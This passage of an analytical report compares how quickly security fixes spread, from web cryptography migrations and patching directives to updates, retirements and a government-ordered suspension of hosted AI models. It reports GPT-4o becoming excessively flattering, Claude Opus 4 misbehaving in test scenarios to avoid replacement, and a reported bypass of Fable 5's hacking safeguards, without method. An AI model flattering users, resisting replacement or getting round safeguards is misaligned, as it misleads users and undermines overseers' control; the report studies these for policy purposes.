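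HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to a PostQuantum.com report that September. HAWK was still under evaluation and no production system used it, so they could withdraw it at once, without any certificate authority having to issue new certificates or any browser having to refuse old ones.

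## Which levers shortened these migrations

A *lever* is any rule, default, deadline or power that an institution can use to make others adopt a fix. Six kinds recur in these cases: refusal by a gatekeeper such as a browser maker, defaults set by infrastructure companies, automatic updates, forced expiry, binding rules, and advice. The table shows which were used in each migration.

| Migration | Flaw became known | Old method refused | Measured lag | Main levers |
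|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 certificates | 2004 (collisions) | October 2011 (Apple) to February 2014 (Windows) | 7 to 9½ years | Refusal |
| SHA-1 certificates | 2005 (theoretical attack) | January 2017 (Chrome) | 12 years | Warnings, ban on new certificates, refusal |
| Debian's weak keys | May 2008 | No general refusal | 30% of servers unfixed after 173 days | Advice, certificate expiry |
| RC4 | March 2013 | Early 2016 (browsers) | About 3 years | Server settings, then refusal |
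| Heartbleed | April 2014 | No refusal | 3.1% of popular sites vulnerable after 58 days | Advice, updates by hosting companies |
| SSL 3 in browsers | October 2014 | November 2014 (Chrome) to September 2015 (Safari) | 1 to 11 months | Refusal |
| SSL 3 in card payments | October 2014 | June 2018 | 3 years 8 months | Industry deadline |
| Post-quantum key exchange | 1994 (Shor's method) | After 2035 (US plan) | 49% of popular sites 19 months after the standard | Defaults |
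| P-256 authority keys | No flaw named; warning in December 2026 | 15 March 2027 (Chrome's plan) | 102 days, if the plan holds | Refusal, certificate expiry |

Ranking the six levers takes some judgement, because the lags start from different kinds of events and nobody has tried all six on the same flaw. SHA-1's twelve years are counted from a theoretical attack, while anyone could exploit Heartbleed on the day it became public. The order below is based mainly on how much of an installed base each lever has moved, with less weight given to changes that something else could explain.

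### Refusal by a gatekeeper

Refusal comes first because it works even on owners who ignore everything else: a site that nobody maintains simply stops opening.

The best evidence comes from the migration away from SHA-1, which years of advice had failed to bring about. Google told certificate authorities in February 2014 that it wanted to phase SHA-1 out. That August, Chromium's developers found that 6.2% of the certificates Google had logged since 2012 used SHA-1 and would still be valid in 2017. Without the 2014 certificates, the figure was 4.1%, so the problem was growing.

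Certificates could then last up to five years, so some SHA-1 certificates could have stayed in use until early 2020 despite the ban on new ones. Chrome began rejecting them in January 2017, which shortened their use by up to three years.

Refusing an old option has little effect on servers that keep it only as a fallback, so many servers still accepted SSL 3 for years after browsers had dropped it. Gatekeepers can also be slow to act, as Chrome was with MD5.

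### Defaults set by infrastructure companies

A company that handles encryption for millions of websites can upgrade them all by changing one setting. The clearest example is post-quantum key exchange. In March 2026, about 76% of sites with company-managed encryption used it, compared with 7.5% of sites whose owners managed their own.

Providers also seem to have had more influence than governments over which version websites use. ML-KEM, the new standard, comes in three sizes, and the United States, Australia and India prefer the largest in their official guidance. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that nearly all the sites that had switched used the same hybrid, which contains the middle size.

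Companies that package software for others have similar influence. Kumar (2026), in *Who Patches the Lightning Network?*, studied a payment network built on Bitcoin, whose members run open-source programs on their own machines. These machines, called nodes, announce which features they support. Kumar used announcements from 814 days between May 2023 and October 2026 to work out which release each node was running.

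Many owners get their Lightning software through platforms such as Umbrel, which has its own app store. The three largest waves of upgrades to LND, one of the main Lightning programs, each involved between 262 and 385 nodes and came about a day after Umbrel published a new version. Since June 2025, 17% of LND upgrades have happened in the 48-hour periods after platform releases. These periods make up 4.4% of the time, so they contained about four times as many upgrades as an even spread would give.

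A default helps only if the company decides to change it, and several large cloud companies were slow to adopt TLS 1.3. Companies are also more willing to add a new method than to remove an old one, which is why defaults rank below refusal.

### Automatic updates

With automatic updating, owners don't have to notice a patch and install it. Nappa and colleagues' study of Windows computers gives the best measured comparison with manual updating. It covered 1,593 flaws in ten programs and found that programs with automatic updates took significantly less time to patch half of the vulnerable machines. Chrome, which always updated itself, had the most complete patch coverage.

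The first few weeks matter most because attackers are working at the same time. In one study, the median share of vulnerable machines already patched when an exploit was released was at most 14%. All but one of the exploits the study detected in real attacks appeared while more than half of the machines were still vulnerable.

Part of Chrome's advantage could come from its users or its engineers. The type of user clearly made a difference, since software developers took a median of 24 days to patch half of their vulnerable machines, compared with 45 days for users in general.

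GitHub, which hosts software projects, reported a smaller difference in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021). Projects patched 1.4 times faster if they had tools that automatically proposed security updates. The comparison was observational, and teams that turn on such tools may already be more careful than others.

Automatic updates fail when a machine has a second copy of the flawed code that the updater doesn't track. Nappa and colleagues describe a computer with a current version of Adobe's Flash player in its browser and an old one inside Adobe Air, a system for running web applications on the desktop. An attacker could send a video file that opened in the old copy. Some printer drivers installed their own version of Adobe Reader, so owners could have an outdated copy without choosing to install it.

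### Forced expiry

Each certificate has an expiry date from the start, so no one has to decide anything in the middle of an emergency. Chrome's plan for P-256 depends on these expiry dates, because nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline.

Software can work the same way. Kumar notes that old software releases for Zcash, a cryptocurrency, expire when the network upgrades, and that Lightning has no similar mechanism.

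Expiry ranks below automatic updates because nobody has yet measured how well it works in an emergency with today's short-lived certificates. It also only forces owners to replace what expires. After the Debian flaw, some owners got a new certificate for the same weak key, which left them no safer.

### The US directive on exploited flaws

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a public catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using. CISA's *BOD 22-01* ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each one by a set date. The standard limit was two weeks, or six months for flaws whose catalogue identifiers dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and agencies had to take equipment off the network if they couldn't fix it in time. But the directive set no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek.

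Two sets of measurements compare federal agencies with organisations that the directive does not cover. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley) describes the first, which CISA published in 2023. The second is in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a report for the security company Bitsight. Bitsight scans organisations from outside, over the internet, and looked for about a fifth of the listed flaws in more than a million of them.

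| What was measured | Federal agencies | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more (Goldstein and colleagues) | 72% | 31% |
| Critical flaws with a one-week deadline fixed on time (Edwards) | 53.6% | 34.2% |

CISA's comparison group was made up of state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that had signed up for its scanning service. If federal agencies would otherwise have improved by the same 31%, the directive reduced their share of long-open flaws by about a further 59%. That assumption is generous because the two groups may have started from different levels. The comparison group also received scan results from CISA, which may have contributed to its improvement.

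Edwards found that, across all deadlines, federal agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws on time than other organisations, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. The agencies' size may explain part of this difference, since large organisations generally fixed flaws faster than small ones. Edwards does not say how the agencies compared with other organisations before the directive.

Edwards also reports that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw, against 621 days for an unlisted one, but this is weaker evidence of the directive's effect. Most of these organisations weren't bound by the deadlines, and the listed flaws were more serious, as nearly 60% were critical, compared with 30% of unlisted flaws. Organisations fixed listed and unlisted flaws of medium severity at almost the same speed. They fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted critical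 flaws, but they may have been reacting to news of attacks instead of to the list.

The catalogue was only advice for everyone outside the federal government, and it did not stop repair rates from falling. CyberScoop reported Verizon's finding that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

In June 2026 CISA replaced the fixed deadlines with ones that depend on risk (CISA, 2026). Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that is under attack, lies in a system exposed to the internet, and lets an attacker automate the break-in and take control (CyberScoop, *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell into this group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines by 7 December 2026. Beardsley,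 who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

### Payment cards and government purchasing

Industries can set binding deadlines too. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the security rules for businesses that handle card payments. In April 2015 it gave them until June 2016 to stop relying on SSL and TLS 1.0. That December it postponed the deadline to 30 June 2018, according to its *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015).

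The PCI Security Standards Council (2015) said the migration had proved technically simple but "a lot of business issues surfaced". Even after the new deadline, payment terminals could keep using the old protocols if somebody had verified that known attacks didn't work on those terminals (PCI Security Standards Council, 2018).

The postponement gave businesses two more years to use protocols that the council had already judged unsafe. Its effect on servers is harder to establish. Just under a quarter of all servers still accepted SSL 3 a month before the final deadline, but that count doesn't separate businesses that take cards from everyone else. Most shoppers were safe by then because their browsers had dropped SSL 3. A fair test would need separate counts of card-handling and other servers before and after June 2018.

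Governments can also use their purchasing power. New national security systems, which BOD 22-01 does not cover, must support post-quantum cryptography from January 2027. That gives suppliers a reason to build it into products that other customers also buy.

A purchasing rule works only as fast as buyers replace their equipment. If an agency replaced a tenth of its equipment each year, the rule would have reached 40% of it by the end of 2030, when the allowance for older equipment ends, and the agency would have to update the rest or replace it early. CISA uses purchasing differently in its 2026 directive, by telling agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

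### Advice and notification

Advice is quick and inexpensive to send, but it mostly influences people who would have acted soon anyway. Durumeric and colleagues' emails about Heartbleed raised the share of contacts who had started patching by 12.7 percentage points after eight days. Kumar found that public warnings had less effect. Only one of the 12 testable security announcements about Lightning software was followed by faster upgrades.

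That July 2026 announcement concerned a program called Core Lightning. Nodes one release behind then upgraded at 3.87 times their previous rate, while the rate for those further behind barely changed. This fits a more general pattern in the LND data, where nodes more than one release behind when a new version came out had about a fifth of the odds of upgrading in any given week. When Core Lightning's developers later asked owners who couldn't upgrade to go offline, 23.4% of the nodes on the newest release did so, compared with 11.0% of the nodes that were behind.

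The clearest failure came after a batch of LND flaws were published in August 2026. Two months later, 71% of the nodes exposed at the time still ran an affected release. The fixes were not new, since Lightning developers typically announced a flaw about eight months after releasing its fix.

Official advice has worked little better on government websites. Silva, Ribeiro and colleagues tested 3,068 government sites in the winter of 2022–23 for *A worldwide overview on the information security posture of online public services* (2023). About a third still accepted TLS 1.0, and slightly more accepted 1.1, more than a year after both were formally deprecated. Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since about 52% of sites supported TLS 1.3 in both high-income and low-income countries, and the most widely used encryption library is free.

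### What would have happened anyway

The emails about Heartbleed, which rank last among these levers, are the only intervention here that researchers assigned at random, so the estimate of their effect is the most reliable.

Several other levers have a comparison group but no random assignment. Federal agencies differ from local governments, and owners who hand their encryption to Cloudflare differ from those who manage their own. Such differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap in post-quantum adoption, which is very large, but they could much more easily explain a 15-point gap in meeting deadlines. Some reported successes have no comparison group. A CISA official told The Record that federal agencies' exposure to listed flaws over the internet fell by 79% between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but some of that fall could have happened without the directive.

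The effect of browser makers' refusals to support an old technology is hard to test because they apply to all users at nearly the same time. One check is whether use was already falling. Use of RC4 was, and the refusal ended what remained but did not cause most of the decline.

Private networks are a rough control group because browser makers exempted many of them. MD5 certificates could still appear there after they had disappeared from public websites. Private networks also differ from the public web in other ways, particularly in the age of their equipment, but the contrast suggests that old methods last longer where nobody refuses them.

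Popular sites in the United States and Australia had higher post-quantum adoption than those in Britain, India, France or Germany. The use of large providers explains this difference better than government mandates do. Of the countries that Wickramasinghe and colleagues surveyed, only the United States and Australia made the transition mandatory for government and critical systems, but those mandates don't bind the private companies behind most popular sites.

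Faster patching may not reduce break-ins proportionally. Security teams often compare patching rules by testing them on records of past attacks. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) examines how attackers' responses can reverse the result of such comparisons. If every organisation hurries to fix the flaws on a public list, attackers have more reason to use flaws that aren't on it.

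### Objections to forced migration

Hard deadlines break equipment that still works, and the people affected may have no way to update it, as with old phones that could not read SHA-2 certificates. Chrome's removal of MD5 in 2011 was a documented planning failure. Companies discovered that their security products no longer worked with the browser, often because the products themselves had insecure settings.

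Chromium's developers answered this by giving more warning next time. They also argued that waiting would hurt the owners of old systems, because after January 2016 a site that still depended on SHA-1 could not get a replacement certificate if another flaw like Heartbleed exposed its key. Narrow exceptions such as the card industry's are reasonable for equipment that can't change, provided it doesn't endanger anyone else. That condition was hard to meet with SHA-1 because one forgery could threaten everyone.

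A second worry is that these levers give a few companies control over the whole web. Google can decide which certificates work in Chrome, and it also runs a certificate authority that competes with the ones it judges. In Google's defense, competition kept the authorities from abandoning SHA-1 on their own, and Google's own authority has the most work to do under the P-256 rule.

These replies explain why somebody has to act first, but not what would restrain a browser maker that acted badly. Users can normally do that by switching browsers, but browser makers removed that check when they agreed to drop RC4 together.

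The most serious technical objection is that a system able to send a fix everywhere can send a faulty one just as widely. Dumitraș (2015), who also worked on the Windows study, describes a conflict between updating quickly enough to prevent attacks and avoiding damage to other software on the same machine. An owner who waits a few days lets others discover a bad patch first but gives attackers more time.

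Releasing an update in stages, as Mozilla did with its SHA-1 ban, reduces this risk. BOD 22-01 also guards against it. CISA takes a flaw off its list if the patch causes worse problems than the flaw, and relists it once the maker has corrected the patch.

Neither precaution would necessarily have caught Debian's faulty change to OpenSSL, which produced guessable keys for 20 months before the announcement. A staged release helps when a bad update causes visible problems, but the affected servers kept running normally and their keys looked ordinary.

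## 2023 to 2026: fixing models that the developer runs

The developer of a hosted AI model can set the defaults, push updates and refuse old versions, while on the web different companies do these things. Its fixes reach everyone who uses its chatbot or a model alias, and users don't have to install anything.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models and many others, can move a customer's reserved capacity from one model version to another in 20 to 30 minutes without interrupting service. Repairs have taken longer, from a few days to about a month in the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail. The companies spent most of that time noticing the problem, finding its cause or deciding what to do.

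### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which the company considered a possible danger to mental health. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

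| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night changes its system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version back |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI reports that GPT-4o traffic is using the previous version |

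OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to notice the problem and less than a day to decide what to do. It released a new system prompt the same night to reduce the worst effects. Restoring the old model took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults, and MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that paying subscribers were still waiting on Tuesday. CTV News quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging the problem on Sunday. The new prompt followed within hours, and free users had the old model back within about two days of his statement.

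OpenAI could have caught the flaw earlier. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so a trial that measured whether users liked the model was unlikely to expose the problem.

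The repair was also unusually easy because OpenAI had a better version ready to restore. If every earlier version had shared the flaw, the company would have needed to train a new model or build a filter first. In 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter to block a reported way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards and released it as the model returned from a government-ordered shutdown.

### Three faults in Claude Code

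Some faults take much longer to trace. In March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes. These changes affected the quality of Claude Code's work, not its safety, but a company would have to notice, diagnose and fix a safety flaw in much the same way.

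| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster answers | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Deciding to reverse it |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Finding the cause |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Noticing the effect |

Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning on purpose. When users complained, it first made the setting easier to find, but most people didn't change it, and the company eventually restored the old default.

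The deletion bug was harder to find. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead it did so on every later turn, so the model lost the reasoning behind what it was doing. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

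Anthropic had tested the instruction about shorter answers for several weeks without seeing any harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction in its next release.

Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Claude Code also runs partly on customers' computers. Anthropic released the fix for the deletion bug on 10 April in a numbered release of the program, but some copies may have received it later.

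User feedback helped both companies recognise these faults. Feedback works when users dislike the result, such as when a programming assistant becomes forgetful. But someone who persuades a model to produce weapons instructions has no reason to complain, so developers may take longer to notice a dangerous flaw than an annoying one.

### Customers who stay on an old version

Customers who stay on a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, don't receive new versions. Five of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied document snapshots that a customer can *pin*, meaning that the customer's software keeps requesting that version.

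Customers who pin a model version avoid frequent changes, each of which may require new tests. The alias deepseek-chat, for example, covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate desktop software in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*. Retesting one of an agent's stored skills takes two to four model requests per task and must be repeated at every model change. In two changes between models from the same developer, they found no skill that clearly switched between helping and hurting, so some of this caution may be unnecessary. They did not test a move to another developer's models.

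Pinning also protects customers from bad updates. Customers using OpenAI's fixed GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024 never received the flattering version. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI never published a later fixed snapshot of GPT-4o. Software developers who wanted the newer ChatGPT version had to use the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed in February 2026.

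Microsoft lets customers on its standard service choose how to handle new versions:

- **Upgrade early:** the customer moves when Microsoft sets a new default version.
- **Upgrade at retirement:** the customer stays on the old version until Microsoft retires it, then moves automatically.
- **Never upgrade:** the customer stays on the old version, and the software stops working when Microsoft retires it.

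Only customers who choose to upgrade early would get repaired weights before the old version's retirement.

Providers can reach users who stay on older versions by changing the system around the model. For example, a filter can check requests to every version, including pinned ones. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could also switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This reached people who had deliberately stayed with GPT-4o, and the switching became one of their complaints.

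### How much notice customers get

A snapshot's retirement date limits how long customers can stay on it, and most get months of notice.

| Provider | Minimum notice for ordinary models | Faster route for safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months (3 for specialised versions) | Shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None in its retirement policy |
| Microsoft | 60 days | Emergency retirement for security or compliance problems |
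| Amazon, models launched before 7 September 2026 | 6 months | None in its retirement policy |
| Amazon, models launched since then | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | OpenAI's exception applies to GPT-6.1 Sol |

Preview models get less notice, about two weeks at OpenAI and 30 days at Microsoft. When Microsoft launches a model, it also sets a retirement date, normally 18 months after launch, so customers can find out the date long before the formal notice.

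Customers don't always get the published minimum notice. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its remaining GPT-4o snapshots would stop working on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half of the company's six-month minimum, and its schedule doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI had given the full six months for GPT-5.

Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. An earlier version of its policy promised at least six months, and it gave that much for the retirements it announced in January and June 2025. Since December 2025, every notice period listed in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* has been 60 to 62 days. If Anthropic announced a retirement on the day a flaw became public, its ordinary procedure would remove the flawed snapshot from its own service in about two months.

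Retiring models also saves money. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. It also lists a safety risk of retiring them. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced when it had no other option. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, so it could bring a retired model back.

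### Cloud companies keep their own schedules

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company whose retirement dates can differ from the developer's. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it. The gap was 338 days for Cohere's Command R. Amazon Web Services' *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* confirms both of Amazon's end dates and shows that the delay was longer in some regions.

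| Model and place | Developer's retirement date | Amazon's end date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Canada | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 494 days |
| Cohere Command R, United States | 15 September 2025 | 19 August 2026 | 338 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Canada | 20 April 2026 | 27 November 2026 | 221 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku, most regions | 20 April 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 143 days |
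| Claude Opus 4.1, United States | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 156 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all listed regions | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | 129 days |

These gaps show that when a developer stops serving a model, it is not automatically removed from other companies' services. The retirements were ordinary, so the gaps are not evidence that Amazon kept serving a model it knew to be dangerous.

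Amazon encourages customers to leave a model before its end date. Once Amazon marks the model for retirement, new customers can't use it, and existing customers may lose access if they send it no requests for 15 days. For many older models, the developer can also raise the price after at least three months. These measures reduce the number of users, but those who depend on the model most can keep using it until the end date.

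When a model has a safety problem, it matters whether the cloud company would follow the developer's emergency timetable. AWS's *Model lifecycle* says that OpenAI's own retirement terms, including the exception for safety, apply to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Amazon's service. For most other models, the policy says only that Amazon's dates apply. Private contracts may contain emergency terms that customers never see.

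A cloud company can also retire a model sooner than the developer does. Microsoft scheduled its last standard GPT-4o version for retirement on 1 October 2026, 105 days before OpenAI's date. But it lets customers who have trained GPT-4o further on their own data keep those versions until October 2027, while OpenAI retires such versions together with the original.

Filters also differ between services. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models, and that this filter is absent from OpenAI's own API, the interface other companies' software uses to access the models. A fix to one company's filter may therefore do nothing for the other's customers.

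### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users can also slow a change by persuading the developer to undo it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion. Other posts came from people who had built their work around it, and some paying customers objected on principle to losing the choice of model. OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth.

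OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, when it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, though that could still have been several hundred thousand people, based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025. Protests continued, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

Even then, GPT-4o remained available elsewhere. The table combines OpenAI's and Microsoft's schedules, including an extension for business and education customers. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes that extension. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

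| Where GPT-4o was available | End date | Days after first removal |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary use | 13 February 2026 | 190 |
| Microsoft, two older versions | 31 March 2026 | 236 |
| Custom GPTs for business and education customers | 3 April 2026 | 239 |
| Microsoft, last standard version | 1 October 2026 | 420 |
| OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 | 525 |
| Microsoft, versions customers had trained further | 1 October 2027 | 785 |

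Whether this counts as a slow safety fix depends on how harmful GPT-4o was. OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was evidence of the danger, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. If the critic was right, bringing the model back prolonged the risk for those most attached to it.

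But many users had other reasons to object. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people also questioned whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had made its decisions fairly. People who use a campaign's hashtag mostly support it, so these posts can't be used to estimate how common these views were among all users.

OpenAI could probably resist such pressure more easily if the danger were severe and well documented. GPT-4o's flaws were harder to separate from the qualities its users valued. The model's return within a day also shows that little of the 190-day delay in ChatGPT had technical causes.

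### Quick changes that outsiders cannot check

The fastest fixes are changes that customers do not have to approve or know about. Abraham and Bucknall found that these changes are also difficult to check when they compared nine developers and seven companies that host models. They used public documents and ordinary access to the services to answer 29 questions about matters such as version names, release notes and safety reports. One researcher assigned the scores, and a co-author then audited the evidence. Whenever they found no developer following a practice, they searched again for counterexamples.

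Eight of the nine developers kept public release notes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running.

Only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had tested, so it came closest to letting outsiders verify which version it served. Customers still had to trust that they were receiving that snapshot with the same filters and instructions. The study measured what companies disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean a company failed to test or repair its models.

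This secrecy makes the lag hard to measure. Researchers cannot scan a hosted model to confirm which version, prompt and filter it is using, the way they could scan the internet for servers vulnerable to Heartbleed. They can test its behaviour, although six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use broadly enough to discourage it.

Updates released with little notice can also spread faults. OpenAI did not prominently announce the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users, because it expected the effects to be subtle. It later admitted that it had included too little information in the release notes. Users who noticed the change in ChatGPT's behaviour would have had trouble connecting it to a particular update.

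Announcing each version and leaving it unchanged solves part of this problem. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A tester who records the hash can later confirm that the service is running the same version. But keeping old versions available can also leave flawed ones in use.

A provider can act quickly and still inform people by changing a filter first and publishing a dated note afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar rule, under which providers would log changes to prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period. A large enough change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation. They give only illustrative thresholds, and acknowledge that companies might tune their models to whichever tests the rule used.

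Publicly describing a new filter in detail could help people get around it, but a short note saying what kind of harm it addresses and when it took effect would reveal much less. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith. This could shorten the lag directly, because outside testers might find dangerous flaws that ordinary users would never report.

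## June 2026: a model switched off by government order

All of the hosted-model changes described so far were voluntary. In June 2026 the US government forced a change on Anthropic, and within hours the company withdrew two models from all customers.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their own systems.

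On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

### How long the shutdown took

| Eastern time, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials that his researchers have found a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
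| Friday 12 June, 1pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source |
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| About 8:50pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| About 9:26pm | Amazon's cloud service announces that it is revoking access in all regions |
| 9:59pm | One customer's requests to Fable 5 start failing |
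| Friday 26 June | The government lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |

Judging by one customer's record, the shutdown took four hours and 38 minutes from the directive. The customer, Willison (2026), ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute until one failed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also puts the end of access at about 10pm. The times of the two company notices come from copies in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and are correct only if the site's clock runs on UTC.

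Cloud companies moved almost as fast as Anthropic. Amazon announced the cut-off at Anthropic's request about four hours after the directive. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, the same day. Amazon had previously kept some retired Claude models running for months after Anthropic's own end dates. Its speed this time shows that those delays were due to scheduling, not technical difficulty.

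### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message Willison's script received recommended Claude Opus 4.8. But software that requested Fable 5 by name could stop working until someone changed the name. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that requests to it through Netlify, a web-hosting company, were failing on 13 June.

Finding every such request could take some work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised customers to look for aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that might still point to the suspended models. Customers also had to consider whether their contracts or industry rules required new tests before they switched to a substitute.

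A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The suspension also stopped organisations from using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. Many allied governments were already relying on Mythos for this work, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

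Nobody appears to have published a total for customers' losses. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built much around it. A later order would probably have caused larger losses.

### Whether the flaw justified a recall

Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing Fable 5. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had used the bypass to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

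An official told Axios that the government also wanted time to strengthen its own security systems and that the model had to stay locked down until it had done so, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised this with the company.

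Officials said the order was a last resort. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details when they first called.

That night, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It wrote that every company's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a bypass that worked across a wide range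 of hacking tasks. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks that got past the safeguards.

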